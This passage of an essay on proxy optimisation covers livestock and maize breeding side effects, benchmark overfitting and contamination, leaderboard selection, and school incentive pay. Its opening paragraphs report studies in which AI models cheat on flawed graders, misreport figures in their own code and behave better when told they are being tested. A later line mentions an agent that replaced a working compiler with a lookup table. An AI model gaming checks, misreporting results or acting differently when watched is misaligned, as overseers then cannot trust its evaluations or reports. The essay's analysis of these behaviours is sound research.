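A model that recognises a test may also behave better during it. In the environment where Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time, peralice added one line to the prompt stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, and the rate fell to 7%. With the same line, Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader, and in some planted environments it misreported the numbers in its own code. peralice concluded that Fable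 5.2 exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does and has improved mainly on the planted loopholes. The work took a few days and covered a small number of environments, and peralice calls it very tentative.

Anthropic's own audits also suggest that its models are recognising tests more often. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 showed signs that the model took the situation for a test and let that affect a choice, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

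Similar caution applies to the 0% for GPT-6 Astra. A note added to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication warns that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

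## Long-term selection in plants and animals

Breeders have been optimizing proxies for much longer than AI developers have. They measure a trait such as milk yield, breed the animals that score highest, and repeat this each generation. The measured trait is the proxy, and the goal is usually an animal that is productive, healthy and fertile. Optimization strength depends on the number of generations and how selective the breeder is, neither of which converts into nats or training steps. Some programmes have run for more than a hundred generations, and researchers have often measured traits that breeders were not selecting for.

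### The breeder's equation

How quickly a trait responds to selection depends on its heritability, written h². Hill (2010), in *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*, defines this as the share of a trait's variance that comes from differences in breeding value, meaning the expected performance of an animal's offspring. Selection intensity, i, is how far the chosen parents are above the average, in standard deviations. Keeping the best fifth gives an i of about 1.4. If σ_x is the standard deviation of the selected trait, then

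response per generation = i × h² × σ_x

Suppose pigs' weights have a standard deviation of 10 kg and a heritability of 0.4. The heaviest fifth average about 14 kg above the mean, and their offspring average about 5.6 kg above it, because only the heritable part of the difference is passed on.

Other traits change too, because many genes affect several traits. The genetic correlation, r_g, measures how closely the breeding values for two traits go together, from −1 to 1. Selecting trait x changes an unselected trait y by

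correlated response = i × h_x × h_y × r_g × σ_y

where h_x and h_y are the square roots of the heritabilities. Selection raises the average breeding value for x by i × h_x of its own standard deviations. Breeding values for y then move r_g times as far, and their standard deviation is h_y × σ_y.

For example, suppose the selection intensity i is 1.4, the heritability is 0.4 for the selected trait and 0.05 for the other, and their genetic correlation is −0.3. Each generation, the selected trait gains 1.4 × 0.4 = 0.56 standard deviations, while the other loses 1.4 × 0.632 × 0.224 × 0.3, or about 0.06. If nothing else changes, twenty generations raise the selected trait by 11.2 standard deviations and lower the other by 1.2. The average animal is then at about the 12th percentile of the original population in the unselected trait.

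In this model both traits change in straight lines, so the gap grows steadily. If the goal is a weighted sum of the two traits, true value rises forever unless a standard deviation of the unselected trait is worth more than about nine times as much as one of the selected trait, in which case it falls from the first generation. True value rises and then falls only if the harm accelerates. For example, if a standard deviation of the selected trait is worth 1 and the harm is 4 times the square of the other trait's loss in standard deviations, true value peaks at about generation 20 and is back where it started by generation 40. Accelerating harm is plausible for a trait like fertility, since a small drop in a cow's fertility does little harm but an infertile cow produces no more calves.

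### A century of maize

In 1896, C. G. Hopkins began selecting maize at the University of Illinois for the oil and protein in its kernels. Dudley (2007), in *From Means to QTL*, describes the experiment, which was still running more than a century later. From a single variety, the researchers created separate lines for high oil, low oil, high protein and low protein. Each year they analysed individual ears and planted seed from roughly the best fifth.

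The table's figures for 1896 and 1947 come from *Illinois chemical strains*, a note by the university's agronomists, and the later figures come from *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection*.

| Line | 1896 | 1947 | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| High oil | 4.7% | 13.5% | 20% |
| Low oil | 4.7% | 0.8% | 1% |
| High protein | 10.9% | 19.2% | 32% |
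| Low protein | 10.9% | 5.1% | 4% |

According to Dudley, the high lines progressed much further than anyone could have predicted. By generation 61, the high-oil and low-oil lines were 34 of the original population's standard deviations apart, and both were outside the range of any unselected maize. The high-oil line gained 0.22 percentage points of oil per generation over the first nine generations and still gained 0.16 per generation over generations 59 to 100.

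The gain per unit of selection fell much more, from 0.50 in the first nine generations to 0.08 in generations 59 to 88. Progress probably continued because ears in the high lines had become more varied, so the best fifth were further above the average. Dudley attributes the long response mainly to a large number of genes whose useful variants were rare in the original maize. The environment also affected progress, as the high-protein line's gain per generation rose from 0.14 to 0.26 points after the researchers added nitrogen fertilizer.

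The low lines made no progress after generation 76. The low-oil line had almost no oil left to lose, and Hill presumes that the low-protein line had reached the minimum that a seed needs to survive. *Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding* similarly attributes the oil plateau to the limits of measurement and the protein plateau to physiology.

The low-protein plateau is an example of natural selection counteracting artificial selection. Suppose the chosen parents average 1.4 standard deviations above the population mean, but the most extreme of them have the fewest surviving offspring. If the parents' average is only 1 standard deviation when weighted by surviving offspring, a heritability of 0.4 gives a response of 0.40 standard deviations instead of 0.56. If the weighted average falls to zero, the trait stops changing even though it is still heritable. This limits how far breeding can change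 anything that reproduction depends on, but it does not prevent other harms. Artificial selection can also outweigh natural selection. Hill reports that many mutations persist in selection experiments only because their effect on the selected trait outweighs their damage to survival or fertility.

After 48 generations, the researchers started new lines from each of the four and selected them in the opposite direction to test whether any genetic variation remained. Two generations later, three of the reversed lines had responded, but the reversed low-oil line had changed little. *Proteome balancing of the maize seed for higher nutritional value* reports that protein content eventually reached 7% in the reversed high-protein line, well below the original maize, and 15% in the reversed low-protein line. The effect of decades of selection on protein content was therefore reversible.

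Protein content was also an imperfect proxy for nutrition. According to the same review, most of the added protein was zein, which lacks lysine, an amino acid that people and many animals must get from food. The high-protein line's protein therefore contains an even smaller proportion of lysine than ordinary maize protein does. In trials of generations 65 to 100 of the high-oil line, oil rose from 16.1% to 22.4% while starch fell from 43.5% to 33.6%.

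### Faster-growing chickens

Broilers, chickens raised for meat, changed even faster. Hill presents a trial comparing commercial birds from 2001 with a 1957 line. On the same modern feed, the 2001 birds weighed 3.95 kg at eight weeks and the 1957 line weighed 0.81 kg. Comparisons using old and new feeds indicate that genetics accounts for at least 80% of the difference.

In *Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens* (Knowles, Kestin and colleagues, 2008), trained assessors rated how well about 51,000 British broilers walked, from 0 (normal) to 5 (unable to stand). The birds were about 40 days old and close to slaughter, and farms had already culled severely lame ones. Of the birds assessed, 27.6% scored 3 or more, and 3.3% could barely walk. Studies using painkillers suggest that birds scoring 3 or more can be in pain. Most of the risk factors for poor walking related to growth. For example, flocks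 with longer dark periods, when birds eat less, walked better.

The survey covers one period and includes no 1957 birds, so it cannot show how lameness changed as selection continued. Lameness rates also varied between companies. At the first visits, 8.5% of one company's birds scored 3 or more, compared with 22.7% to 29.7% at the other four. Rapid growth therefore does not determine how many birds go lame. *Effects of broiler strain and stocking density on causes of death*, a Danish study, found leg disorders in more than 10% of birds that died or were put down on farms, with no significant difference between production types.

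Natural selection probably does little to reduce lameness in broilers. The birds that farmers fatten descend from the breeding stock and die without reproducing, so their lameness doesn't reduce the number of offspring their parents have.

The heart has also lagged behind the rest of the body. In *Distinct genes and pathways associated with transcriptome differences in early cardiac development*, a modern broiler's heart made up more than 1.5 times as large a share of body weight as a slower-growing line's at six days old, but a smaller share by day 21. *Managing broiler production challenges at high altitude* reports that muscle growth has outpaced heart and lung growth, which can leave birds short of oxygen and prone to ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen. However, *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality*, a 2026 review, cautions against assuming that rapid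 growth inevitably causes heart failure.

Broiler growth rates may be close to levelling off. Tallentire, Leinonen and Kyriazakis (2018), in *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits*, modelled how much more a bird could eat and how much leaner it could get. At the time, a broiler took about 34 days to reach a slaughter weight of 2.2 kg, and they estimated that further selection could shorten this by only 1.2 days. If they are right, the proxy will level off, and so will the pressure that breeders can add by selecting for growth.

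### More milk and fewer pregnancies

Dairy cattle provide the clearest measurement of a side effect, because researchers kept some cows out of the selection programme. Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues (2019) report in *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* that annual milk yield per cow rose by 79% between 1964 and 2004, from 6,309 kg to 11,324 kg. Over the same period, the time cows took to conceive increased by about 30 days. Both increases were nearly linear.

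The University of Minnesota had kept an unselected line of Holsteins since 1964, under the same conditions as a line it selected for milk. Yield and fertility did not change in the unselected line, while the selected line followed the national trends. Changes in housing and feed should have affected both lines, so selection is the best explanation for the decline in fertility. Ma and colleagues also found that 198 genes with known roles in fertility lay in or near the parts of the genome that selection had changed.

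Many things affect fertility on farms, so estimates of the link are smaller than the hypothetical example assumed. *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production* cites a heritability of 0.04 for daughter pregnancy rate, the percentage of non-pregnant cows that become pregnant in each 21-day period. Its genetic correlation with protein yield was −0.18. With the example's other assumptions unchanged, the loss would be about 0.03 standard deviations per generation, roughly half as much as in the example. A decline this slow is easy to miss from one generation to the next, particularly because fertility varies so much for other reasons.

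The gap between yield and overall merit clearly grew over those 40 years, but the records do not show that true value fell. Farmers gained about 5,000 kg of milk a year per cow, but the cows became pregnant later, and whether this was worthwhile depends on the costs. If the goal includes the cow's health, the higher veterinary expenses that Ma and colleagues mention also count.

### Are side effects the rule?

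Rauw, Kanis and colleagues (1998) reviewed the problem across livestock in *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals*. Their main finding, according to *Immune response from a resource allocation perspective*, is that animals from highly productive populations seem to be at greater risk of behavioural, physiological and immunological problems. Rauw and colleagues suggest that animals have limited resources, so those that put more into production have less for other demands, such as coping with stress. A later meta-analysis, also cited in the immune-response paper, found that selecting poultry for faster growth greatly weakened their immune function.

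A review of undesirable side effects cannot show how often selection has neutral or beneficial ones. *A Hypothesis and Review of the Relationship between Selection for Improved Production* cites a study in which selecting poultry for body weight had the benefit of making the birds less aggressive, as well as evidence that selecting hens for egg production made them more aggressive. If resources are limited, as the resource explanation assumes, production should have hit a ceiling in more programmes than it has. *How much energetic trade-offs limit selection* raises the possibility that plentiful feed has led researchers to overlook the limits.

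### Correcting the index

Breeders can respond to a side effect by selecting on an index, a weighted sum of several traits. Suppose the measured values of the two traits in the hypothetical case are uncorrelated because environmental influences offset the genetic link. If the breeder ranks animals by x + w × y, with both traits in standard deviations, trait y stops falling when w is 0.3 × h_x / h_y, or about 0.85. Trait x then gains 0.39 standard deviations per generation instead of 0.56, about 30% less.

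The US began genetic evaluations of daughter pregnancy rate in 2003, according to *Genome-wide association and genomic prediction for a reproductive index*. The measure doesn't account for how many inseminations a pregnancy takes, so the US added conception rates to its evaluations in 2010. *Identification of genes associated with reproductive function in dairy cattle* reports that breeding values for daughter pregnancy rate have since improved, partly because the indexes that rank animals by economic value now include fertility.

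Selection produced only part of the recovery. *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds* dates the rise in pregnancy rates from about 2000, before the new evaluations, and actual rates rose more than genetic rates did. Better management, including scheduled insemination, explains much of the difference. Still, the genetic trend is good evidence that breeders can reverse a side effect once they measure it and give it weight in selection, even when its heritability is very low.

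Several leg-health traits in commercial broiler lines also improved substantially over 25 years of selection, despite partly unfavourable genetic correlations with body weight, according to a study described in *Locomotor Health in Modern Broiler Chickens* (Lisiecka, Kościów and Łukasiewicz Mierzejewska, 2026). Lisiecka and colleagues say it is unresolved whether such gains can fully offset the strain of continued selection for growth and breast meat. Slowing growth is a more direct remedy, but Tallentire and colleagues estimate that a bird that takes 56 days to reach slaughter weight needs 27% more feed energy than a fast-growing one.

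Breeders of laying hens needed a different measurement as well as a different weighting. A hen's own egg count does not include her effect on other hens. If she lays 10 more eggs than average but her pecking makes each of her eight cage mates lay 2 fewer, the cage produces 6 fewer eggs overall. Selecting the best individual layers could therefore favour the birds that do the most damage. *Genetic parameters for social effects on survival in cannibalistic layers* explains that selecting individual hens for survival has mostly worked poorly, partly because it ignores this effect on cage mates.

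*The prospects of selection for social genetic effects* describes experiments in which Muir and colleagues housed hens in family groups, nine to a cage, and kept or rejected each family by the group's performance. Mortality fell from 68% in generation 2 to 8.8% in generation 6, about the same as for unselected hens that lived alone. Because the unselected hens were not in group cages, the comparison does not rule out that other changes between generations reduced mortality, but a fall this large in four generations is hard to explain without selection.

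### How far the breeding record carries

These records cover far more rounds of optimization than most experiments with AI systems, and some include an unselected control, so they are strong evidence that side effects can grow steadily for decades. They are weaker evidence about sudden failures, because cows cannot alter their milk records and breeders can select only among animals that are born, which differ from their parents through existing genetic variants and a few new mutations. The coding agent that replaced a working compiler with a lookup table made a much larger change in a single step.

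The limit set by genetic variation can still be very distant. Hill gives a standard result that the total response available from the initial variation is about 2N times the early response per generation. N is the effective population size, roughly the number of animals that contribute equally to the next generation. For some modern cattle breeds N is about 100, so the total is about 200 times the early response per generation. The formula assumes very many genes with tiny effects and ignores harm to the animals, so it does not mean that a cow could change that much.

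People could also notice side effects and change the goal of selection. This helped in dairy cattle, but the national fertility evaluation came almost 40 years after the start of the decline that Ma and colleagues describe. Selection has become faster since then because breeders now use DNA to choose young bulls without waiting for their daughters' milk records. *Assessment of Genetic and Health Management of Tunisian Holstein Dairy Herds* reports that this cut the average age gap between US bulls and their fathers from seven years to less than two and a half. The change especially helped traits with low heritability, such as daughter pregnancy rate. But *Inbreeding and runs of homozygosity before and after genomic selection* found that average inbreeding in North American Holsteins, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.12 to 0.15 between 2011 and 2016. When generations are shorter,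 a side effect that is the same size in each generation builds up in fewer years, so breeders have less time to notice it and change the index.

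## Repeated use of the same machine learning benchmark

Machine learning researchers, like breeders, often select on the same measure for many generations. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or pictures with known answers, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. The score is a proxy for how well the model does on new examples of the same kind or, more ambitiously, on the work the benchmark is meant to represent.

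Researchers should not train on the test examples, but they still learn from them indirectly. One team publishes a model and its score, and other teams copy the best designs, change something and test again on the same examples. The whole field is therefore searching for models that score well on one test set, and some of the gains could come from quirks of its examples. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, lists this problem among the standard criticisms of benchmarks, along with Goodhart's law. The natural measure of optimization strength here is the number of models tested.

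### How far a reused test could mislead

Suppose a test has n examples and researchers choose k models before seeing any scores. Each score differs a little from the model's true accuracy by chance. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the probability that one model's score is off by more than ε to 2e^(−2nε²). The probability that at least one of the k scores is off by that much is at most k times larger. Setting this to 5% and solving for ε gives

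ε = √( log(40k) / (2n) )

The error grows like √(log k / n), so it hardly increases with the number of models. But researchers do look at earlier scores. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) explain in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that a simple strategy that adapts to those scores can produce an error as large as √(k/n). The table compares the two errors for a test with 10,000 examples, leaving out constant factors in the last column.

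| Models tested | Error if chosen in advance | Worst case if chosen adaptively |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 points | 10 points |
| 1,000 | 2.3 points | 32 points |
| 1,000,000 | 3.0 points | no limit |

To see how adaptation can do this, suppose someone submits 1,000 sets of random guesses to a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions. The best set would score about 51.6%. If the person then reversed the answers in every set that scored below 50% and answered each question by a majority vote of all 1,000 sets, the combined answers would score about 60%. With 10,000 sets, they would score about 79%. On new questions, they would still score about 50%. The method works because each score gives a little information about which guesses were right.

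Organizers can make it harder to overfit to the test set by adding random noise to the scores they report. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) proves that, in principle, a test set can then support a number of adaptive queries nearly exponential in its size. But organizers often report the exact score.

### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested whether this had happened to two image benchmarks that researchers had reused for almost ten years. They collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, using the same sources and the original labelling instructions. Models from a decade of research were all less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

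Later models lost less accuracy on the new test than earlier ones did. If the drop came from adapting to the old test, they should have lost more, because their designers had seen more scores. On CIFAR-10, a model's accuracy on the new images was about 1.69 times its old accuracy minus 72.7. A model that improved from 90% to 95% on the old test would therefore improve from about 79% to 88% on the new one, and the gap between its two scores would shrink from 10.6 points to 7.2. The slope for ImageNet was 1.11. The ranking of models barely changed on either benchmark.

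Models probably scored lower on new ImageNet images because those images were harder, not because the original test had been reused. Recht and colleagues asked online workers which candidate images showed each class, then built three test sets that differed in how often workers had picked the images. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test for one set, 3.2 points lower for another, and 2.1 points higher for the set of images that workers picked most often. All three sets contained only correctly labelled images, so small choices in building a test can affect accuracy more than years of reuse.

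The experiment does not completely rule out overfitting. Recht and colleagues point out that reuse could have lowered every model's new score by about the same amount. A harder test should also produce a slope above 1 when models already score close to 100% on the easier one, and this could hide a small amount of overfitting.

### Kaggle competitions

Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, provides a cleaner test because it usually splits each competition's test set at random into a public part and a private part. Contestants see their score on the public part after each submission, but only the private part decides who wins. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each.

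In the most popular competition that used accuracy as its score, contestants made 35,247 submissions against 249,344 public examples. With k submissions and n public examples, the worst-case error is √(k/n), or about 38 percentage points here, but public and private scores were nearly equal even among the top tenth of submissions. Another competition had 24,263 submissions against only 3,171 public examples, so the worst-case error exceeds 100 points and sets no useful limit. The public and private scores of its top submissions differed by only about a point, and the private scores were slightly better.

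Roelofs and colleagues found small signs of overfitting. Gaps between public and private scores that were too large to be chance were most common among the top submissions and least common among each team's first submission, as one would expect if people were adapting to the public scores. The gaps were typically under one point, though. The competitions with large gaps had very small test sets or non-random splits, and Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test examples. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also found that public and private scores generally move in parallel, though some competitions have large gaps.

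Kaggle contestants have a reason to avoid overfitting, since the private score determines the prize. A company that advertises a benchmark score usually faces no private test afterwards, so the Kaggle results may understate overfitting on other leaderboards.

### Why the worst case did not happen

Reusing a test set inflates scores less than might be expected, partly because researchers' models are alike. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models and found that two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. If a test set overstates one model's accuracy, it will also overstate that of most others, so each new model adds less chance of a lucky score than an independent one would. For ImageNet's 50,000 test images, the standard calculation guarantees that measured accuracy is within one percentage point of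 true accuracy for about 257,000 models chosen in advance. Allowing for similarity raises that number about fourfold.

Researchers also learn little from most scores. Blum and Hardt argued in *The Ladder* (2015) that a test stays reliable much longer if people react only to new records. Suppose 1,000 submissions set 20 records, and the organizers announce only the records, to the nearest tenth of a point. If a team always responds to the same announcements in the same way, it could submit about e^198 different models across all possible sequences of announcements. The formula for models chosen in advance then limits the error to about 10 points on 10,000 examples. If the organizers reported every exact score, the limit would be 68 points.

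*Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) applies similar reasoning to a finished model. It measures how much information an expert would need to reconstruct the model if the expert knew the field only as it stood when the test was created. If 500 bits are enough, the model is one of at most 2^500, and the formula limits the gap between its accuracy on 50,000 test images and its true accuracy to about 6 points.

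Having more possible answers may also reduce overfitting, as *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) investigates. A wrong guess on a yes-or-no question reveals the right answer, while a wrong guess on ImageNet rules out only one of 1,000 classes.

Some of this protection depends on people building models in the usual way. The person submitting random guesses used information from every score and did not copy anyone's design. An automated search designed to exploit a leaderboard could do the same, so the good record of ImageNet and Kaggle under human researchers is weak evidence about how benchmarks would hold up against such a search.

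### Publishing only the best of many variants

Selection can inflate a score without any adaptation. On Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard for language models, people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and the votes determine each model's rating. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies tested many private variants and could choose to publish only the best result, which is best-of-n selection with votes as the proxy. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4.

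Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena, the organization that runs the leaderboard, replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company exploits this noise when it publishes the best of several results. The reported intervals were about ±20 points. If these are 95% intervals, the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 20 points too high on average, and the best of 1,000 about 32 points too high, so the gain from luck grows slowly with the number of variants.

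Real variants differ in quality, so part of the gain from picking the best one reflects a better model. The paper's simulations are a poor guide to the size of the gain, because the paper reports about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Several of its researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The paper recommends publishing every variant's score. Arena says any company may submit as many private variants as capacity allows. Its April 2026 policy requires a company that gets a score for an unreleased model to promise to release that model within two weeks. This helps people check that the scored model is available to them, but does not by itself limit how many variants the company tried.

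### Test answers in the training data

Language models learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from the web, and that text can include a benchmark's questions and answers. This is called contamination. Unlike adaptive overfitting, it can happen in a single training run without anyone looking at a score.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, measured this by having people write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The new set, GSM1k, closely matched the old one. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved slightly more of the new problems than the old ones.

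Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K questions word for word tended to have larger drops, which suggests partial memorization. But even the models with large drops had learned some mathematics. Phi-2, a small model, did 6% worse on the new problems and still solved more than half of them.

The strongest models of the time showed little or no gap. Zhang and colleagues think these models had become good enough at arithmetic that having seen the questions no longer mattered. Part of their evidence is that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of overfitting. The other possible explanation is that developers chose the training data more carefully. Either way, the gap did not grow as models got stronger, but the best models answer nearly every question correctly, which leaves little room for a gap.

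### Two coding benchmarks that OpenAI abandoned

Contamination has been harder to avoid in programming. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports and change requests from open-source projects, and a model passes a task if its code passes the project's tests. OpenAI released it in August 2024 and stopped using it 18 months later. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the reasons.

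OpenAI had another model try to extract the benchmark's contents from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks, so they had seen at least part of the benchmark in training. OpenAI also found evidence that this exposure made models more likely to succeed, but did not estimate how many points it added to their scores.

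Some of the tests were also flawed. Experienced engineers reviewed 138 tasks that a strong model had often failed and found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them, such as tests that required a function name the task never mentioned. That makes about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model with no inside knowledge might not get much above 84%. The best score was already 80.9%. Near that ceiling, remembering the original fix is one of the few ways left to improve. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and its reasoning for one of them included a required setting it remembered from the software's release notes.

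OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation five months later. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the tasks were broken. One review put the share at 27.4% and another at 34.1%.

A model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would therefore have scored between 66% and 73%. The top model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least a quarter of the broken tasks. Some broken tasks had tests so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass, but reviewers put these at only 4.1% or 9.4% of the benchmark. Other passes probably came from guessing or remembering details missing from the task descriptions. Broken tasks alone can't explain the rise from 23.3%, so a large part of the progress was real.

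Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, objects that OpenAI published its findings without saying which tasks were flawed, so nobody else can recalculate the scores. Ganhotra also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have mentioned signs of memorization in footnotes to their own benchmark results, and proposes publishing an audit with every leaderboard, including a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks.

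### When the benchmark measures too little

A benchmark can also become less useful even if nobody has overfitted to it and no answers have leaked. The cause determines whether a new test would help.

| Cause | How the score rises | Would a new test of the same kind help? |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive overfitting | People choose designs that happen to suit the test examples | Yes |
| Contamination | The model trains on test questions or answers | Yes, until the new test leaks |
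| Measuring too little of the goal | The model improves only at what the test covers | No |

*SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case of the last problem in software migrations, where a programmer moves an entire project from old technology to new. Existing benchmarks check only whether the program behaves correctly, so an agent can pass by copying the old code. New tests of the program's behaviour would not catch this, however many were added, because the old code behaves correctly. *SWE Refactor Bench* therefore checks that the migration happened before testing behaviour.

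Chatbot Arena has a milder version of the problem. Singh and colleagues trained a model on instructions and replaced up to 70% of them with data from the leaderboard. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from the same kind of prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. The model got better if the goal is to satisfy Arena's voters, but if the goal is a generally more useful model, most of the gain widened the gap between its win rate and its usefulness.

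## Stronger incentives and measured performance in organizations

Companies that build language models gain customers and prestige from a high benchmark score. Other organizations tie a metric directly to pay, jobs or funding. For example, a state may pay bonuses to schools whose exam marks rise, and technology firms set similar targets for the metrics behind their rankings. In these cases, the size of the reward or penalty is a natural measure of optimization strength. The social scientist Donald Campbell argued in 1976 that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". *The Design of Performance Pay in Education* (Neal, 2011) uses a simple model to explain this claim, known as Campbell's law.

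### A model of distorted effort

The model comes from work by George Baker (1992 and 2002) and is a special case of the multitask model of Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*. An employee divides effort between two tasks, a = (a₁, a₂), at a personal cost of (a₁² + a₂²)/2. The employer values the result at f·a, which means f₁a₁ + f₂a₂, but can only observe a metric g·a and pays a bonus of b for each unit of it. The employee gains most by putting effort b × g₁ into the first task and b × g₂ into the second. The bonus rate that creates the most value after subtracting the cost of effort is

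b = (f·g) / |g|² = (|f| / |g|) × cos θ

where θ is the angle between f and g. If the metric points in exactly the direction of the goal, cos θ is 1. If it rewards only things the employer does not care about, cos θ is 0 and the best bonus is nothing.

Suppose a shop assistant can sell goods or help customers with problems. Both matter equally to the employer, so f = (1, 1), but the metric counts each unit of selling twice and ignores helping, so g = (2, 0). The assistant puts 2b into selling and nothing into helping. Output is 2b, effort costs 2b², and the surplus is 2b − 2b².

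| Bonus rate b | Metric | Output | Cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | −1.5 |

Whether there is a turning point depends on whether true value means output or surplus. Output keeps rising with the bonus, and the gap between the metric and output grows steadily. The surplus peaks at a bonus of 0.5 and is negative above 1, because the assistant keeps working harder after the extra output stops being worth the effort. Base pay only determines how the two of them share the surplus.

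Surplus eventually falls as the bonus b rises even with a perfect metric, g = (1, 1). In that case it is 2b − b², which peaks at 1 when b = 1. The flawed metric halves both the best bonus and the surplus at that bonus.

In this version, selling more doesn't make helping harder. Neal also considers a teacher for whom the two tasks compete for the same hours. Suppose the teacher works 10 hours a week without a bonus and spends all of them on good teaching. An hour of good teaching is worth 1 and raises the score by 1, while an hour of coaching for the test is worth 0.2 and raises the score by 2. The cost of effort depends only on how far total hours are from 10, so with any bonus b, however small, the teacher does best by switching entirely to coaching for 10 + 2b hours. With a bonus of 0.1, the score rises from 10 to 20.4 and the true value falls from 10 to 2.04. Raising the bonus further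 increases the true value slightly.

In this second version, even a small bonus does almost all the damage that a large one would. Real teachers presumably care about their pupils and would switch less abruptly. But Holmstrom and Milgrom's framework can explain why employers often pay fixed wages even when good measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to incentives. Neal adds that incentives could still help where teachers were already doing very little, since there is less good teaching to lose.

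### American state tests and a test without consequences

American schools provide some of the best evidence because a second test can be used to check gains on state exams. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of pupils in each participating state. Schools face no rewards or penalties for the results, so teachers have little reason to coach for it. It works much like a held-out test, although it covers somewhat different material from any one state's exam. Researchers compare gains in standard deviations, where a gain of 0.1 moves an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

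Kentucky introduced a new state test in 1992 and paid bonuses to schools that met their targets. Education Week (1998) reported that the entire staff of some failing schools went on probation. In RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores*, Koretz and Barron examined how much of the large score gains represented real learning. According to Neal, scores on the state test rose dramatically from 1992 to 1996, but Kentucky's NAEP scores improved only modestly, no faster than national trends would have predicted.

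*Exploring Data and Methods to Assess and Understand the Performance of SSI* (Lee, McIntire and Coladarci, 2004) compared mathematics gains in Kentucky and Maine from 1992 to 1996. This comparison is more relevant to the strength of incentives because Maine published its schools' results, which put some pressure on them, but attached no rewards or sanctions.

| State and grade | Gain on state test | Gain on NAEP | Gap |
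|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, grade 4 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Kentucky, grade 8 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Maine, grade 4 | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| Maine, grade 8 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

The average gap was 0.28 in Kentucky and 0.27 in Maine, so Kentucky, which had the stronger incentives, did not have a clearly larger gap. The comparison is crude because two states are too few to settle the question, even with perfect data. Both states also dropped multiple-choice questions during these years, which makes the scores harder to compare over time. The Kentucky figures are based on the share of pupils reaching a standard, while the Maine figures are based on average scores.

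Other evidence suggests that stronger incentives can raise true value. Neal describes a study by Hanushek and Raymond (2005) of NAEP scores as states introduced accountability systems in the 1990s. States that threatened real sanctions gained noticeably more than states that only published school report cards, which gained little at most. Kentucky's pupils also made some real progress later. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reported that the state's gain in fourth-grade reading between 1994 and 1998 held up after researchers accounted for pupils excluded from the test.

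### Texas and its missing correlation

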